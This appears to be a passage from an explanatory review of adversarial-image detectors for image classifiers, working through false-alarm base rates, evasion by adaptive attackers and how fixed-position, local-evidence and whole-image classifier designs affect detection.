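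For the review, two specialists in adversarial images also examined heatmaps of a clean bird image and an altered one that the network classified as a cat. One saw little difference, while the other saw coloured pixels concentrated in the clean image's map and scattered in the altered image's map. Both criticised the maps, and one said they needed validation before anyone based decisions on them. Two people's readings of a few heatmaps can't show how well specialists would do in general, but their disagreement is a reason not to rely on visual inspection.

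### How many alarms are correct?

When manipulated pictures are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false alarm rate is low. ExAD's weakest results were 98% detection and about 1.1% false alarms. Suppose a service with these rates receives 100,000 pictures, 100 of them manipulated. It would catch 98 of the manipulated pictures and wrongly flag about 1,099 of the other 99,900. Only 98 of its roughly 1,197 alarms, or about 8%, would be correct.

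The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common manipulation is:

| Detector and test result | Alarms correct if 1 picture in 1,000 is manipulated | Alarms correct if 1 in 10 is manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| ExAD: 98% caught, 1.1% false alarms | 8% | 91% |
| ML-LOO: 95% caught, 10% false alarms | 0.9% | 51% |
| Blacking out top pixels, best ImageNet attack: 97% caught, 33% false alarms | 0.3% | 25% |

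If 1 in 1,000 images is manipulated, a detector that catches 98% of manipulated images must keep its false-alarm rate to about 0.011%, a hundredth of ExAD's, for 90% of its alarms to be correct. Measuring a rate that low takes far more clean images than the 10,000 in a standard test set, which would produce about one false alarm.

The review's precision figures also depend on how common manipulated images are. If its CIFAR-10 test used equal numbers of clean and manipulated images, a precision of 99.6% and a recall of 93.5% imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.35%. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would fall to 21% if 1 image in 1,000 were manipulated.

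A service can reduce false alarms by acting only when two detectors both raise an alarm. If each detector has ExAD's rates and their errors are independent, the service catches 96% of manipulated pictures, and about 89% of the alarms it acts on are correct. But the same unusual photographs may confuse both detectors, which would make the gain smaller. ExAD itself raises an alarm if any one of its five maps looks wrong, which catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

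When 8% of alarms are correct, a person has to check about 12 flagged images to find one that was manipulated. That may be acceptable for a few hundred scans a week, but not for a site with millions of uploads.

### What would reliable detection imply?

The high detection rates above come from attacks that did not try to evade the detector, and many detectors have been defeated by attackers who knew about them. In tests against such attackers, ExAD's average detection rate was still over 88%, while PASA's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.98 to 0.69.

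Tramèr's result gives another reason for caution. It shows how to turn a detector that works for changes up to a given size into a classifier that withstands changes up to half that size, by searching nearby images for one the detector accepts. On CIFAR-10, ExAD accepted and correctly labelled about 84% of clean photographs. If its detection rate held for every possible change of up to 0.3 per pixel, the search would yield a classifier that labels about 84% of photographs correctly under any change of up to 0.15 per pixel.

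Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 classifiers with changes of 8/255, about 0.03, and even adversarially trained networks make many mistakes at that size. A classifier that performed well against changes nearly five times as large would be remarkable, even if the search made it too slow to use.

It is much more likely that ExAD misses many untested changes. The result doesn't contradict ExAD's measured detection rates, which cover only six attacks, and it doesn't make detectors useless against attackers who use standard tools.

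### What does each classifier design offer a detector?

All five studies tested ordinary networks, so none shows whether a fixed-position or local-evidence classifier is easier to protect with a detector. What follows is inferred from how the designs work.

Changing the pixels that a fixed-position classifier ignores has no effect on its label, its scores or its response to noise, so none of these can reveal the change. That is harmless if the only concern is a wrong label, but not if the aim is to find any tampering. The interquartile range also fails on such a classifier. If the classifier reads only six of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, the other 778 always score zero, so both quartiles are always zero. A detector could compare the six scores with one another, but six are too few for a useful comparison. It could instead check whether the six pixels fit their neighbours, but it would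 then have to read more of the image, which defeats part of the purpose of reading only six pixels.

Blacking out the top pixels would probably cause many false alarms too, because the classifier uses only six pixels and a clean picture may lose its label when one of them is removed. The test works best when clean pictures have redundant evidence and altered ones don't.

A local-evidence classifier can help locate a patch, because the patch changes only the scores of regions it touches. Suppose a BagNet has 676 regions and the right class leads by an average of 5 points per region, or 3,380 in total. A patch that touches 36 regions has to shift the balance by an average of about 94 points in each of them to erase that lead. A block of scores that extreme is easy to spot. A faint change across the image can spread the same shift over all 676 regions, at 5 points each, without making any region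 stand out. An alarm based on unusual scores comes with no guarantee, unlike the certificates for local votes.

A whole-image classifier may register a diffuse change better than a BagNet does, because values deep inside it combine pixels from the entire picture. ML-LOO's use of middle layers and PASA's results on faint changes fit this idea, but establishing it would require running the same tests on a BagNet. Locating a patch does not require a local design, since Jha and colleagues showed that an ordinary network can also reveal one.

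A detector could combine the two designs by using a local branch and a whole-image branch, and raising an alarm when their labels disagree. On ImageNet, this would raise too many false alarms because the branches differ so much in accuracy. In the PatchGuard tests, ResNet-50 labelled 76.1% of clean photographs correctly and BagNet 56.5%, so they must disagree on at least 19.6% of clean photographs. On the easier ImageNette, the accuracies were 99.6% and 95.9%, so they must disagree on at least 3.7%. DetectorGuard avoids most of these false alarms by ignoring cases in which its BagNet finds nothing.
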